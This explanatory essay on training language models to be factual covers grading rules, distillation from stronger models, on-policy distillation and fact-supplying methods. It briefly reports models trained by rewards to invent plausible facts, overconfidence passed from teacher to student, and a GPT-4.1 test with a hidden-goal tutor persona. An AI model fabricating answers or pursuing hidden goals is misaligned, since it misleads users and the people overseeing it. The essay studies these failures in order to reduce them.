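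OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version clarifies how to handle questions with false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". It also removes guidance for models that predate reasoning.

The Model Spec describes the behavior OpenAI wants, but OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow it. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. This could easily happen with abstentions; for example, a model might learn never to answer questions about people. OpenAI also says that teaching a model to express the right amount of uncertainty may require different techniques from teaching it to follow instructions.

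Anthropic and Google also publish guidelines for their models' behavior. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the three companies' guidelines, using 2,360 prompts and other language models to judge the answers. It found significant and consistent discrepancies between the guidelines and the models' behavior. These results cover all kinds of behavior, so they don't show how often the models failed to express uncertainty, but they are a reason not to assume that trained models do what the published guidance describes.

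### Why grading differs from writing

The Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

A writer who has looked up the designers of the Forth Bridge can always produce the first outcome in this ranking, so writers who follow the ranking will meet the expert standard. Grading the model's own answers by the same ranking teaches it something different, because those answers are sometimes wrong.

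Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model gets the opening years of obscure bridges right 25 percent of the time, guessing scores −0.5 points on average, so training for a higher score teaches it to say "I don't know". If it gets the years of famous bridges right 95 percent of the time, answering scores 0.9 points on average, so training teaches it to answer. The grader only has to check each answer against the facts, and the same grading rule would teach a better-informed successor to answer more often.

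The Model Spec's ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how sure the model should be before it answers. The two sets of invented scores below both follow that ranking.

| Outcome | Strict scores | Lenient scores |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | −0.1 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 | −0.2 |

Under the strict scores, a model does best to give no answer if its chance of being right is below 56 percent, hedge between 56 and 83 percent, and answer confidently above that. Under the lenient scores, it should answer confidently whenever its chance is above 17 percent, and hedging is never the best choice. A developer who tells graders only which outcomes are better, not how much better, leaves out most of what determines how often the model will guess. OpenAI's advice to consider the seriousness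 of a mistake helps, but it includes no numbers.

InstructGPT got its numbers from people's preferences. OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt, then trained a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs they preferred. The scores r determine the predicted chance that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

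The gap between two scores therefore depends on how consistently people prefer one answer, not on how much harm the other would do. It also depends on whether they notice mistakes. Suppose contractors can't check an obscure date, and 60 percent of the time they prefer a plausible wrong date to an honest "I don't know". A reward model that fits these choices will score the wrong date about 0.4 higher, and training will then encourage the language model to invent dates.

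Putting helpfulness first, as OpenAI did for its training data, could make this worse. InstructGPT made things up more often on closed-domain tasks than the model trained only with SFT, which is consistent with that possibility. But training on rankings changed many things at once, so the result doesn't show that the instructions caused the increase.

Good demonstrations still matter when people grade the answers, because graders can only reward an abstention if the model produces one. Suppose the model has learned from an expert to express doubt about one bridge in fifty. The chance that at least one answer expresses doubt is only 8 percent in a set of four and 17 percent in a set of nine, so on most prompts graders would be choosing among confident guesses. Some demonstrations of "I don't know" would give graders more abstentions to reward, even if the writers hadn't matched each one perfectly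 to what the model knows.

Specialists can also write criteria for grading answers instead of writing the answers. For the Forth Bridge, an engineer might award a point for naming Fowler and Baker as the designers, subtract a point for naming anyone else, and leave the score unchanged if the answer names no one. These criteria use the engineer's knowledge to check the model's answer without requiring the model to reproduce the engineer's words. They also remain valid for the next model, because they are based on facts about the bridge and not on what a particular model knows.

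Criteria that award points for correct details must also subtract points for wrong ones. Otherwise a guess can only help, and the model learns to include as many details as possible. Someone used to marking exams could easily leave out the deduction, since many exams don't penalize wrong answers.

Grading, however, is a poor way to teach a model a fact it doesn't know. If the model never names Fowler and Baker, the grader has no correct answer to reward, so the engineer's knowledge never reaches the user. Grading can teach a model when to use what it knows and when to admit that it doesn't know.

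### What developers can ask of a writer

Demonstration writers would find it nearly impossible to follow an instruction to include only what the model knows. They can't read facts off the model's weights, and a single answer from the model wouldn't show whether it could give that answer reliably. They may also start work before the developer has finished the model.

Writers could try to guess which claims the model knows and leave out the rest, but even a good guesser would remove a lot of useful information. Qwen 3 4B knew about 79 percent of the factual claims in the OpenAssistant answers. Suppose a writer judged four out of five claims correctly. Out of 100 claims, the writer would remove 17 of the 21 that the model didn't know, but also 16 of the 79 that it did, so nearly half the cuts would be mistakes.

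Writers also can't reliably judge what a model knows by whether they had to look it up themselves. A writer might have to check the year of a famous treaty that almost any model could recall, but know from memory the name of a local headteacher that no model has learned.

Developers could show writers several of the model's answers to each prompt, which would reveal some of what it knows. But generating those answers is most of the work of an automatic check, and developers would have to repeat it for the next model.

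A workable instruction would ask for things a writer can do without knowing the model:

- Check each factual claim, and record which ones needed a source and where they came from. Developers can then test those claims on a particular model without having to find them again.
- Leave out details that don't help the user. A short answer to a question about the Forth Bridge needs the opening year more than the weight of the steel, and each unnecessary figure is another one the model may not know.
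- Report disagreement among experts where it exists, but avoid "I'm not sure", which is a claim about the model.
- Use "I don't know" or "I can't check that" only for limits that follow from how the assistant works, such as having no live source of information.

By design, the last rule gives the model almost no examples of admitting that it doesn't know an ordinary fact, such as who designed a bridge. The developer has to add those after testing the model.

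## What happens when a weaker model learns from a stronger one

Specialists are slow and expensive, so developers often get demonstrations from a stronger model instead. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs or probabilities of a teacher model. The simplest version is ordinary SFT on thousands or millions of the teacher's answers.

The stronger model (the teacher) bases its answers on what it knows, not on what the weaker model (the student) knows, so these answers are expert demonstrations produced in bulk. If the teacher names the designers of the Forth Bridge and the student never learned them, the argument from unseen information implies that the answer teaches the student to guess. Teachers also make up claims, which a careful human expert would not do, and the student learns to repeat these claims.

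Goldberg warned about this in 2023, when many developers were training public base models on answers from OpenAI's GPT models. He expected the method to work well for teaching instruction-following, but not for questions answered from memory. If GPT knew a fact that the student did not, training on GPT's answer would teach the student to make things up. The student might also learn to abstain on questions it could answer, because GPT had not known the answer. For example, a small model trained mainly on medical journals may know a drug interaction that a much larger general model does not. Cheng and colleagues later confirmed the risk of unnecessary abstention when they trained a Llama model on refusals matched to other models.

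Schulman made a similar prediction about Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had trained on answers from an OpenAI model. According to The Decoder, he expected such training to teach a smaller network with fewer facts to follow instructions, but also to make it hallucinate more often.

### Copying ChatGPT's style without its facts

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley (2023) soon tested how much a student learns this way. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they trained three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion), to imitate ChatGPT. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of it came from conversations users had shared online, so it covered a wide range of requests.

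The results looked excellent at first. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, and rated roughly 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal or better. The models also matched ChatGPT's style closely. GPT-4 judged the tone of LLaMA's answers authoritative 57 percent of the time before this training and 99 percent after only 20 million tokens of it, compared with 98 percent for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did the same 13 percent of the time before training and 81 percent after 150 million tokens, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered the same prompt again.

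Factual accuracy did not follow. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | No imitation | Trained on varied ChatGPT conversations | Trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. The imitator's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues warn that crowd workers who don't know a subject can easily miss such errors.

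The fall from 17 to 10 probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions requires an answer of a few words that matches the reference exactly, and the varied conversations taught the models to chat, so a correct answer could be marked wrong. The team suspected a conflict between the conversational training data and the benchmarks. As for the rise in the last column, the models had probably learned mainly how to draw on what they already knew, since they were trained on only 6,000 short questions and answers, far too few to cover the facts in the test.

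The study only partly supports Schulman, because a score that counts right answers doesn't separate invented answers from refusals to answer. Gudibande and colleagues still reached a similar practical conclusion, suggesting that developers may want to avoid imitating better models during fine-tuning because this trains a model to guess. A larger base model helped much more than additional imitation data.

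### Success in mathematics and code

Later work overturned the more general conclusion that imitation transfers style and little else. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, each with a long chain of reasoning before the solution. The answers totaled 8.3 billion tokens, about 55 times as many as the largest set in the Berkeley study, and Phi-4 was a far stronger base model than LLaMA.

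The student, Phi-4-reasoning, gained more than 50 percentage points on competition mathematics and more than 25 on a coding benchmark. On OmniMath, a set of over 4,000 olympiad problems, it scored 76.6 percent, slightly above o3-mini, which scored 74.6 percent at its high setting. It also gained 30 to 60 points on planning and route-finding problems that the training data did not target. The student began using the reasoning format very early in training, but its accuracy kept rising long afterwards, so it was learning more than the format.

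The choice of prompts helps explain why facts caused so little trouble. Abdin and colleagues looked for problems at the edge of what Phi-4 could already do, and preferred problems that needed several steps of reasoning over ones that mainly tested recall. The full solution to such a problem may be new to the student while each step uses rules the student already knows. The solution is therefore close to a matched demonstration in the facts it uses, even though a much stronger model wrote it.

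One of their tests, Kitab, separates remembering facts from reasoning. The model must list an author's books that meet certain conditions, either from memory or with the necessary information in the prompt. Precision is the share of listed books that are correct, and recall is the share of correct books that the model lists.

| Kitab score (%) | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
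| From memory: precision | 19.3 | 23.2 | 37.9 |
| From memory: recall | 8.2 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Information supplied: precision | 88.5 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| Information supplied: recall | 68.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

Distillation made the student better at using information in the prompt. From memory, it listed a smaller share of the right books than before, but a larger share of its list was right. All four scores moved toward the teacher's, including the one where the teacher was worse than the student. This would be expected if Phi-4 had copied o3-mini's caution along with its reasoning and withheld titles it could have recalled, as Goldberg feared. But this is only one benchmark, and the team used no randomness in choosing Phi-4's tokens and a good deal in choosing the other Phi model's, which could also have affected recall.

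### Better answers with more false steps

Scoring only final answers can hide how distillation affects the factual accuracy of a model's reasoning. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* by training Qwen3 8B on solutions that a version of DeepSeek-V3 wrote for medical exam questions. They then had a judge model mark each step of the student's reasoning separately as right, wrong or uncertain, and told it to ignore tone and fluency.

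The student chose the correct answer more often after distillation, but a much larger share of its reasoning steps contained factual errors. The team repeated the experiment with a weaker teacher and with other students. Some rows use a different measure of accuracy, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Student and teacher | Accuracy, before → after (%) | False steps, before → after (%) |
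|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek teacher | 74.7 → 84.4 | 30.6 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, weaker Qwen3 14B teacher | 74.7 → 78.8 | 30.6 → 41.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, DeepSeek teacher | 78.9 → 86.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek teacher | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek teacher | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |

DeepSeek's own solutions had false steps only 17.3 percent of the time, so the student did not simply copy the teacher's mistakes. False steps rose less when the teacher was closer to the student in ability, whether because the teacher was weaker or the student was larger, which fits the argument from unseen information fairly well. The answers became shorter, from 8.8 steps to 7.0 on average. Together these figures imply that the number of false steps per answer rose by roughly a third and the number of true ones fell by about two-fifths.

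Accuracy improved mostly on questions where the correct option had already been the student's second most frequent answer, and distillation made it the most frequent. The student therefore became better at choosing among answers it could already produce, which doesn't require new medical facts, while its explanations took on the form of an expert's. Even on questions the student got right both before and after training, the share of false steps in its explanations rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent, so a developer who checked only final answers would miss the problem.

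Jiang and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as exact, since the levels varied with the judge model. But the increase appeared with every judge, and also when a clinical expert reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The expert marked 27.4 percent of the original student's steps as false, 40.7 percent of the distilled student's and 2.4 percent of the teacher's. One student, Mistral 7B, was an exception. It started with low accuracy and many errors, and distillation improved both its steps and its answers. Demonstrations evidently can do more good than harm when a student is still learning the basic task. The medical pattern also did not appear in the team's tests in mathematics and school science.

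Other researchers have found more fabrication after reasoning distillation, though with less detailed checks. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* reports much higher error rates on three hallucination benchmarks for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In a sample checked by hand, incorrect reasoning steps were the main source of error. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that distillation alone introduces subtler hallucinations, and links the increase to a mismatch between how uncertain a model is and how often it is right.

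### How on-policy distillation works

When a student trains on the teacher's finished answers, it always sees the teacher's text up to the current token. In use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. A student that has never seen a wrong step in its training data gets no practice at recovering from one. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by letting the student write the text:

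1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher processes the same prompt and the student's answer. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, but it writes nothing itself.
3. The developer compares the two models' probabilities at each position.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed.
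5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The usual measure for the comparison is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v, then at each position

KL(student‖teacher) = Σᵥ S(v) log(S(v) / T(v))

Reverse KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. Forward KL swaps the two models, so it weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. SFT on text sampled from the teacher amounts, on average, to reducing forward KL along the teacher's text.

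Suppose the student is solving an equation and drops a minus sign in the third line. In SFT, that line would never have appeared in training. In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives the wrong sign a low probability, so training discourages the error where it occurred. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where the training signal may show that the final answer was wrong but not where the mistake was. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have adopted the method.

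### Why it does not supply missing facts

The mismatch in knowledge remains. Suppose the student has written "The bridge opened in" and must now name a year, which for simplicity counts as one token. The teacher puts most of its probability on 1932, the correct year. The student splits most of its probability between 1930 and 1935 and gives 1932 only 0.1 percent.

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, give formulas for how strongly each loss changes a token's score. Writing D for the reverse KL divergence at this position, the push on token v is

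reverse KL: S(v) × (D − log(S(v) / T(v)))

forward KL: T(v) − S(v)

For the bridge, these give:

| Year | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Push from reverse KL | Push from forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 (true) | 0.1% | 98% | +0.011 | +0.979 |
| 1930 | 50% | 1% | −0.006 | −0.490 |
| 1935 | 49.9% | 1% | −0.005 | −0.489 |

Forward KL pushes up the probability of the true year about 90 times as hard as reverse KL does. Reverse KL scales each token's gradient by the student's probability for that token, so it hardly changes the probability of a token the student almost never produces. The divergence here is large, about 3.9, but nearly all the student's probability is on two years to which the teacher assigns equally low probability, so shifting probability between them doesn't reduce the divergence.

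Some versions of the method compare the teacher's and student's probabilities only for the token the student wrote. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that the teacher's probabilities for all other tokens then have no direct effect on the update. In this example, the teacher could reinforce "1932" only after the student wrote it by chance, which would happen about once in a thousand attempts.

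This teacher also does not show the student when to abstain. If the teacher knows the year a bridge opened, "The bridge opened in" is a good way for it to begin, and it is unlikely to write "I don't know when it opened." The student can therefore learn to start a sentence it cannot finish correctly, just as it can from the teacher's written answers.

### Testing facts against skills

To find out which abilities on-policy distillation transfers, a researcher has to know what the student knew beforehand, and that is almost impossible to establish with ordinary text. Tang and Yang (2026) therefore invented both the facts and the skill used in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*.

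The facts were 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits, for example 7 to the pair 3 and 8, so a model could only memorize the entries. The skill was combining several lookups. In a chain, such as ((a + b) + c) + d, each step uses the result of the step before. In a branching calculation, such as (a + b) + (c + d), the model works out separate parts, keeps their results, and combines them later. Each plus sign here stands for a table lookup.

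All students first learned 20 of the tables and how to follow chains. One teacher then learned the remaining five tables, and another learned branching calculations using only the original 20. Each taught a copy of the original student by on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The control students had a teacher with no extra ability. The scores are averages over four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

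| What the teacher had learned | Test of the student | Accuracy (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching calculations | New branching patterns, familiar tables | 79.1 | 0.7 |
| Five new tables | Single lookups in the new tables | 13.1 | 0.03 |

The students learned the skill well enough to use it on patterns that neither they nor the teacher had practiced. They learned few of the facts, although results varied, and Google's Gemma 2 2B reached 33 percent on single lookups. When students had to use the new tables in a chain of several steps, accuracy was only 0.5 percent, which is unsurprising because one wrong lookup usually makes the result wrong.

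Replacing reverse KL with forward KL restored much of the factual learning, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. Letting the student write the text mainly improved its multi-step calculations. So the difference between facts and skills depends largely on the direction of the KL divergence, as the formulas predict, and not on distillation as such. On real benchmarks, Tang and Yang found that reverse KL raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

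Their tests always called for an answer, so they don't show whether a student that failed to learn a fact became more likely to invent one. Forward KL teaches the missing year by pushing the student strongly toward tokens it finds unlikely. Expert answers teach fabrication in SFT through the same push, so forward KL may bring that problem back.

Chen and colleagues' method uses the same difference in training on mathematics problems. Before training, they had the teacher and the student attempt each of 7,496 problems eight times. For the smallest student, Qwen3 0.6B, 23 percent of the problems showed what they call a knowledge gap, meaning that the teacher solved them at least once and the student never did. Another 54 percent showed a precision gap, meaning that the student solved them sometimes but less often than the teacher. The method uses forward KL for problems with a knowledge gap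 and reverse KL for those with a precision gap, and skips the rest.

The team trained students on the same problems using either forward KL or reverse KL as the only loss. Students trained with forward KL solved 46 to 62 percent of the test problems in the "never solved" group, depending on their size, compared with 40 to 59 percent for reverse KL. Reverse KL did less harm to students' performance on problems they could already solve sometimes. The full method beat ordinary on-policy distillation at all three sizes, by about 1.5 to 2 points on average. Most results come from a single training run, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

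The term "knowledge gap" is misleading if it suggests missing facts, because a student may know every rule that a proof needs and still never find the proof. This would explain why reverse KL did so much better here than with the random tables. A student can often build a new solution from steps to which it already assigns high probability, but it cannot infer an arbitrary year from other years.

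It probably also matters how many answers depend on the hidden information. Abdin and colleagues gave o3-mini detailed safety guidelines while it wrote answers to safety prompts, then removed the guidelines before training Phi-4-reasoning on the answers. The student still tended to write out versions of the guidelines in its reasoning. The same guidelines lay behind every answer, so it had many chances to infer them. An expert's knowledge of the year a bridge opened would also be hidden from the student, but it affects only answers about that bridge.

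There is also evidence that on-policy training can add facts. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the same model. The teacher has a demonstration in its prompt, and the student answers without it. They report better results than SFT on new skills and new knowledge, with much less forgetting. The title of Tang and Yang's paper is therefore too broad as a general rule. Their result applies most directly to a separate teacher that recalls the new facts from its weights.

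### When the teacher favors the wrong answer

On-policy distillation also assumes that the teacher can distinguish good continuations of the student's text from bad ones. Zhan and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong answers the student wrote to the same prompt. They counted how often the wrong answer had the lower reverse KL, which would make training favor it.

This happened on 23 to 27 percent of mathematics prompts and 28 to 39 percent of general knowledge prompts when the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 taught the 4-billion-parameter version. When Qwen3 32B taught Qwen3 1.7B, it happened on 35 to 38 percent of mathematics prompts and 32 to 66 percent of general knowledge prompts. Larger teachers were not reliably better. On SuperGPQA, a set of specialist exam questions, the share rose from 60 percent with an 8-billion-parameter teacher to 66 percent with a 32-billion-parameter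 teacher. The measure adds up over all the tokens in an answer, so a short wrong answer may score better than a long right one partly because of its length. Still, a teacher with far more knowledge than the student may evaluate the student's text poorly.

The team then trained some teachers to suit smaller students and others not to. They rewarded one version for correct answers to which a small model of the same family assigned high probability, and another for correct answers to which it assigned low probability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the two Qwen teachers scored almost the same, 69.4 and 68.3 percent. Their students scored 54.6 and 12.3 percent respectively, compared with 45.7 percent for a student of the unmodified teacher. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how useful its guidance will be. These scores mix knowledge with reasoning, so they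 don't show that the better student had learned to stay within the facts it knew. The approach still resembles matching, since it adapts the teacher to the student instead of editing the teacher's answers one by one.

Zhan and colleagues also describe overconfidence passing from teacher to student. The students of the unsuitable teachers often wrote fluent but false answers with no sign of doubt. The team argues that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teachers for guessing, and that distillation passed this tendency on. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the team identified the pattern by reading examples and using a judge model to find similar ones, and doesn't report the rate of overconfident answers before and after distillation.

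The only numerical sign they mention is a large gap between how often at least one of 16 answers is right and how often the most common answer is right. For the Gemma student on MMLU-Pro, however, that gap shrank from 37 points to 26 after training with the unsuitable teacher. The team also examined only questions that the students had answered correctly before distillation, so missing facts are unlikely to explain those failures. The medical study is better evidence that imitating a stronger model can make a student less factual, because it used an ordinary teacher and measured the change.

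### Noisy teachers and outside text

Even a teacher with the right knowledge makes occasional mistakes, and on-policy distillation has a theoretical advantage in dealing with them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a noisy teacher as a perfect expert that behaves randomly with probability η at each step. The student sees only the noisy behavior but should end up doing as well as the perfect expert.

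If the student learns from a noisy teacher's finished answers, the number of answers it needs grows roughly as (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, where η is the chance of a slip at each token and H is the number of tokens in an answer. A simple calculation suggests why. When η is 1 percent, about 37 percent of answers with 100 tokens contain no slips, but only about one in 23,000 answers with 1,000 tokens does. If the teacher instead comments on text that the student writes, the number of rounds needed by a variant of on-policy distillation grows only as H². Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens then multiplies the number of rounds by 100, while the number of finished answers needed would grow by a factor of about 8,500.

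Sriraman and colleagues confirmed the advantage of on-policy distillation in small experiments on modular addition and school mathematics. With a clean teacher, learning from finished answers did about as well, so the benefit came from coping with the teacher's noise. The theory assumes that the student could learn the perfect expert's behavior, and the main result assumes that the pattern of noise is known. These results are a reason to use on-policy distillation for long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. They don't show how a student could learn facts it doesn't know, such as who designed a bridge.

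Other results favor outside text. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) compares on-policy self-distillation with grafting, which trains on outside text and then merges models. Grafting did better on new tasks and preserved more of the old abilities in all three settings tested: learning from expert solutions to problems the model couldn't solve, improving without a stronger model, and learning facts absent from earlier training. The comparison covers teachers that are copies of the student, not separate, stronger models.

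Training on text a model didn't write can also make a behavior carry over to more situations. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li reported training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit when an answer it had given was wrong. One version used the model's own mistakes, and the other used wrong answers it had never given. Training on the answers it had never given made the model much more likely to confess in quite different situations, such as when it was acting as a tutor with a hidden goal.

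The same outside answers badly damaged GPT-4.1's factual reliability. On questions it had originally answered correctly, the model trained on them was wrong 48 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the model trained on its own mistakes. Chaurasia and colleagues used only one model and mostly a single training run. The outside answers were also deliberately false, so a good teacher's answers should do less damage. But a developer who chooses outside text because its lessons spread further has to expect unwanted lessons to spread too.

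## Ways to use expert answers without requiring facts the model lacks

An expert answer causes problems when the model has to supply a fact it doesn't know. A developer who wants to keep the answer can put the missing fact in the prompt or teach it to the model before SFT. Developers can also train in ways that limit how much new facts damage the model's existing knowledge, and use reinforcement learning after SFT to correct a habit of guessing that SFT taught.

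### Putting the writer's sources in the prompt

If the prompt includes the article the engineer consulted for the answer about the Forth Bridge, the model can find the names Fowler and Baker there and doesn't need to know them already. Developers can therefore reuse the demonstration with any model that can read the article, without first testing what that model knows.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2021, in a project they described in *WebGPT*. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations, mostly for questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and gave the writers a text-based web browser:

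1. The writer searched the web, opened pages and scrolled through them, using a small set of commands.
2. When a passage was useful, the writer quoted it, and the browser saved it as a reference.
3. The writer stopped browsing and composed an answer supported by the saved passages.
4. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the whole process. When the model wrote its answer, its prompt contained the question and the passages it had saved.

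The model learned to look up a fact and then state it, whereas an ordinary demonstration shows only the second step. The team also trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and used it to pick the best of 64 attempts. Judges preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75 percent of the answers were true and 54 percent were both true and informative, better than GPT-3's results without the browser.

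Nakano and colleagues describe most of WebGPT's remaining made-up claims as mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. They didn't measure how often these occurred, because the people judging the answers found subtle ones hard to spot. WebGPT also relied on some unreliable sources. When asked whether making a wish about a dream would bring success, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Access to search did not teach the model when to decline a question. WebGPT almost always tried to answer the TruthfulQA questions, while GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged caution, answered "I have no comment" to 49 percent of them.

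More recent results also support supplying the facts. In the Kitab test, Phi-4-reasoning listed books far more accurately when the prompt contained the necessary information than when it worked from memory, though this test did not involve training the model on sources. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 training study by Thulke and others, who removed demonstrations that were unfaithful to the documents in their prompts. The resulting model kept more closely to the documents it retrieved.

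That filter partly answers Gao's objection to this approach, that any information left out of the prompt makes the model guess without saying so. If the engineer adds the steel's weight from memory and the article doesn't mention it, the model has to guess the weight, and nothing in training marks this claim as different from the rest. A developer can catch this by checking each claim against the supplied sources, and has to do so only once because the check doesn't depend on the model.

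But an expert's knowledge also shapes an answer without appearing in it. A writer who knows that a website is unreliable will skip it, and the demonstration records only that the writer opened a different page. WebGPT's instructions covered how to judge sources, but the team found that the model didn't seem to learn much of this nuance. A writer who already knows half of an answer may also search only for the other half, and a model that copies this will search too little. OpenAI's requirement that references support the answer discourages that habit.

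The main drawback is that the trained model has to search and read whenever someone asks a question. Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, so users may check it less. If a developer later switches search off, the model has to answer from memory, which these demonstrations didn't train it to do.

### Teaching the facts before SFT

If the model learns who designed the Forth Bridge before it trains on the engineer's answer, the answer no longer requires a fact the model lacks. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this idea. Becker and colleagues describe the method as continued pretraining, meaning further training on ordinary text, but unlike in usual continued pretraining, the model doesn't keep the facts. The method uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that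 a developer can attach to a model or remove.

1. Another model splits each demonstration into single statements and rewords each statement several times.
2. Training on these statements stores the facts in a "knowledge" adapter. The base model's own weights don't change.
3. With that adapter attached and frozen, SFT on the demonstrations trains a second, "skill" adapter.
4. The developer removes the knowledge adapter and releases the base model with only the skill adapter.

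During SFT, the model can already recall every fact in the answer, so training does not push the skill adapter toward guessing. This method temporarily changes the model so that it knows the facts in the answer, whereas the usual approach is to edit the answer to fit what the model knows.

The facts don't have to be real. For biographies, the team used only invented people and gave each of them several versions of a life. One knowledge adapter might hold only Avery Linwood's birth year, and another only the birthplace. The request for a biography was the same, but the target answer contained only what the attached knowledge adapter held. To do well, the skill adapter had to learn to report whatever facts the model currently had.

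The team tested Llama 3 8B on 183 real people:

| Training | True share of claims (%) | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT on Wikipedia text | 32.7 | 20.8 |
| SFT only on people the model knew | 41.2 | 15.4 |
| Self-generated answers (FLAME) | 30.3 | 18.2 |
| Invented people, with knowledge adapters | 45.3 | 16.0 |
| Invented people, without knowledge adapters | 15.4 | 20.6 |

Multiplying the columns gives roughly 7 true claims per biography for both ordinary SFT and the adapter method, but about 14 false claims for ordinary SFT and 9 for the adapter method. The adapter method thus made the model more accurate without making it less informative, which Recall Rewrite did not achieve. The last row suggests that the adapters caused the improvement, since the same invented biographies did great harm without them. As in the retest by Becker and colleagues, FLAME did not beat ordinary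 SFT.

Accuracy rose less on the other two tasks, from 69.9 to 74.4 percent on descriptions of medical topics and from 46.4 to 47.9 percent on short questions. The prompts in all three tasks are about a single person or thing, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work on the mixed requests that an assistant receives.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the skill adapter relied on what the model knew. They gave two new knowledge adapters contradictory facts about people who weren't in the training data. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. The model's answer agreed with the attached adapter about 95 percent of the time.

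This method prevents fabrication, but the model doesn't keep the expert's facts, because removing the knowledge adapter removes them too. After training, the model could answer only 4 percent of questions about the invented people, the same as a model that had never seen them. But the developer doesn't have to find out what the base model knows, and can reuse the invented biographies for the next model as long as they aren't in its pretraining text.

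If a developer wants users to get the expert's facts, the model has to know them. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, provide indirect evidence that teaching the model these facts before SFT makes SFT safer. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They used continued pretraining to teach a small Qwen model the facts for 2,000 of these people, using biographies in many different wordings. During SFT, they trained the model on questions about some of those 2,000 people or, for one kind of fact, about the 1,000 it hadn't learned about.

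The team tested the model on familiar people who did not appear in the SFT data. The model got 54.9 percent of birth years right when SFT used only familiar people, but 25.2 percent when the SFT questions about birth years used unfamiliar people. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for the other three kinds of fact.

Teaching facts first can also move the damage to an earlier stage. Dang and colleagues ran a second round of continued pretraining on strings of questions and answers. Accuracy on other people's birth years was 56.0 percent when the birth-year questions in this round were about unfamiliar people and 65.5 percent when they were about familiar ones. With ten times as much data, the figures were 13.0 and 81.7 percent. The team suspects that the number of weight updates caused the difference. Plain questions and answers may also be a poor way to teach facts, since they give the model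 little variety to learn from.

Neither study measured how a model that keeps the new facts responds to questions about things it never learned. The developer also has to repeat continued pretraining for each new model, but can reuse the text.

### Protecting what the model already knows

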